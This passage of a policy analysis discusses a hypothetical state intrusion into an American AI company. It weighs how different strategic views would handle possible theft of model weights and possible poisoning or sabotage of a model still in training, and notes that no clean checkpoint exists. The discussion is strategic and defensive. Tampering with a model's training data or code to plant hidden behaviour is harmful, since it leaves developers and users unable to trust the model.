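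All five signs remain ambiguous. Investigators can learn almost nothing here from movement toward control systems, the most useful sign at a water plant. They could have learned more if the intruder had tried passwords on the cooling system. The filter documents are a little more suspicious than the rest and resemble the switchgear diagrams that Volt Typhoon took from a utility, but a competing AI company would want them too.

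If the intruder had made a small, harmless change to a training file and then undone it, that would look like a rehearsal for sabotage. A steady trickle of outgoing data would suggest that someone was copying the weights. The company should look for both, but leaving the account open in the meantime would be reckless.

Someone who drew the line between copying and implants would treat this as preparation for sabotage, because the account could alter the next model. They would have Washington warn Beijing privately that any tampering would bring severe consequences, but would not seek a penalty for reading the old model's weights. If it turned out that the intruder only wanted to copy the weights and had stolen whichever password was easiest to get, the warning would have been misplaced but would have done little harm.

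Someone who saw the weights as a capability would worry most about the four months without logs. They would assume that China had the old model and ask government testers what it could do. If it was good at finding software flaws, agencies could use the company's own copy to find the same flaws first and get them fixed. Someone with this view would also want a penalty that matched the model's abilities, even if the intruder had never meant to sabotage anything.

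Under the property view, the FBI and the Treasury would handle the case. Investigators would collect evidence for an indictment and watch for a Chinese product that behaved like the stolen model. They might ask to observe the intruder before removing him, as federal officials did for about a month in Littleton. That would be much riskier at an AI company, where a month is long enough to copy the weights or poison the new model. Prosecutors could probably charge the break-in and the theft of the filter documents, but to charge anyone with stealing the model, they would need proof that the weights had left the network.

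To a believer in mutual sabotage, the foothold gave China a view of the American project and a way to disrupt it, both of which Barnett and Scher say the arrangement needs. No president would leave the foothold in place for that reason, but a believer might advise offering China another way to check what the new model was for, so that China would feel less need to break in again. They would also want to know whether the United States had similar access in China. People who would rather the United States won the race would instead harden the data centers and promise severe retaliation for any attack, an approach Delaney also describes.

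All of them would still have to deal with the unfinished model. The intruder was in the network before the model's training began, so the company has no saved version it knows is clean. It could check the data and code as best it can and continue training, or start again and lose four months of work. If it continued and Beijing later hinted at having altered the model, the company might not be able to prove otherwise.
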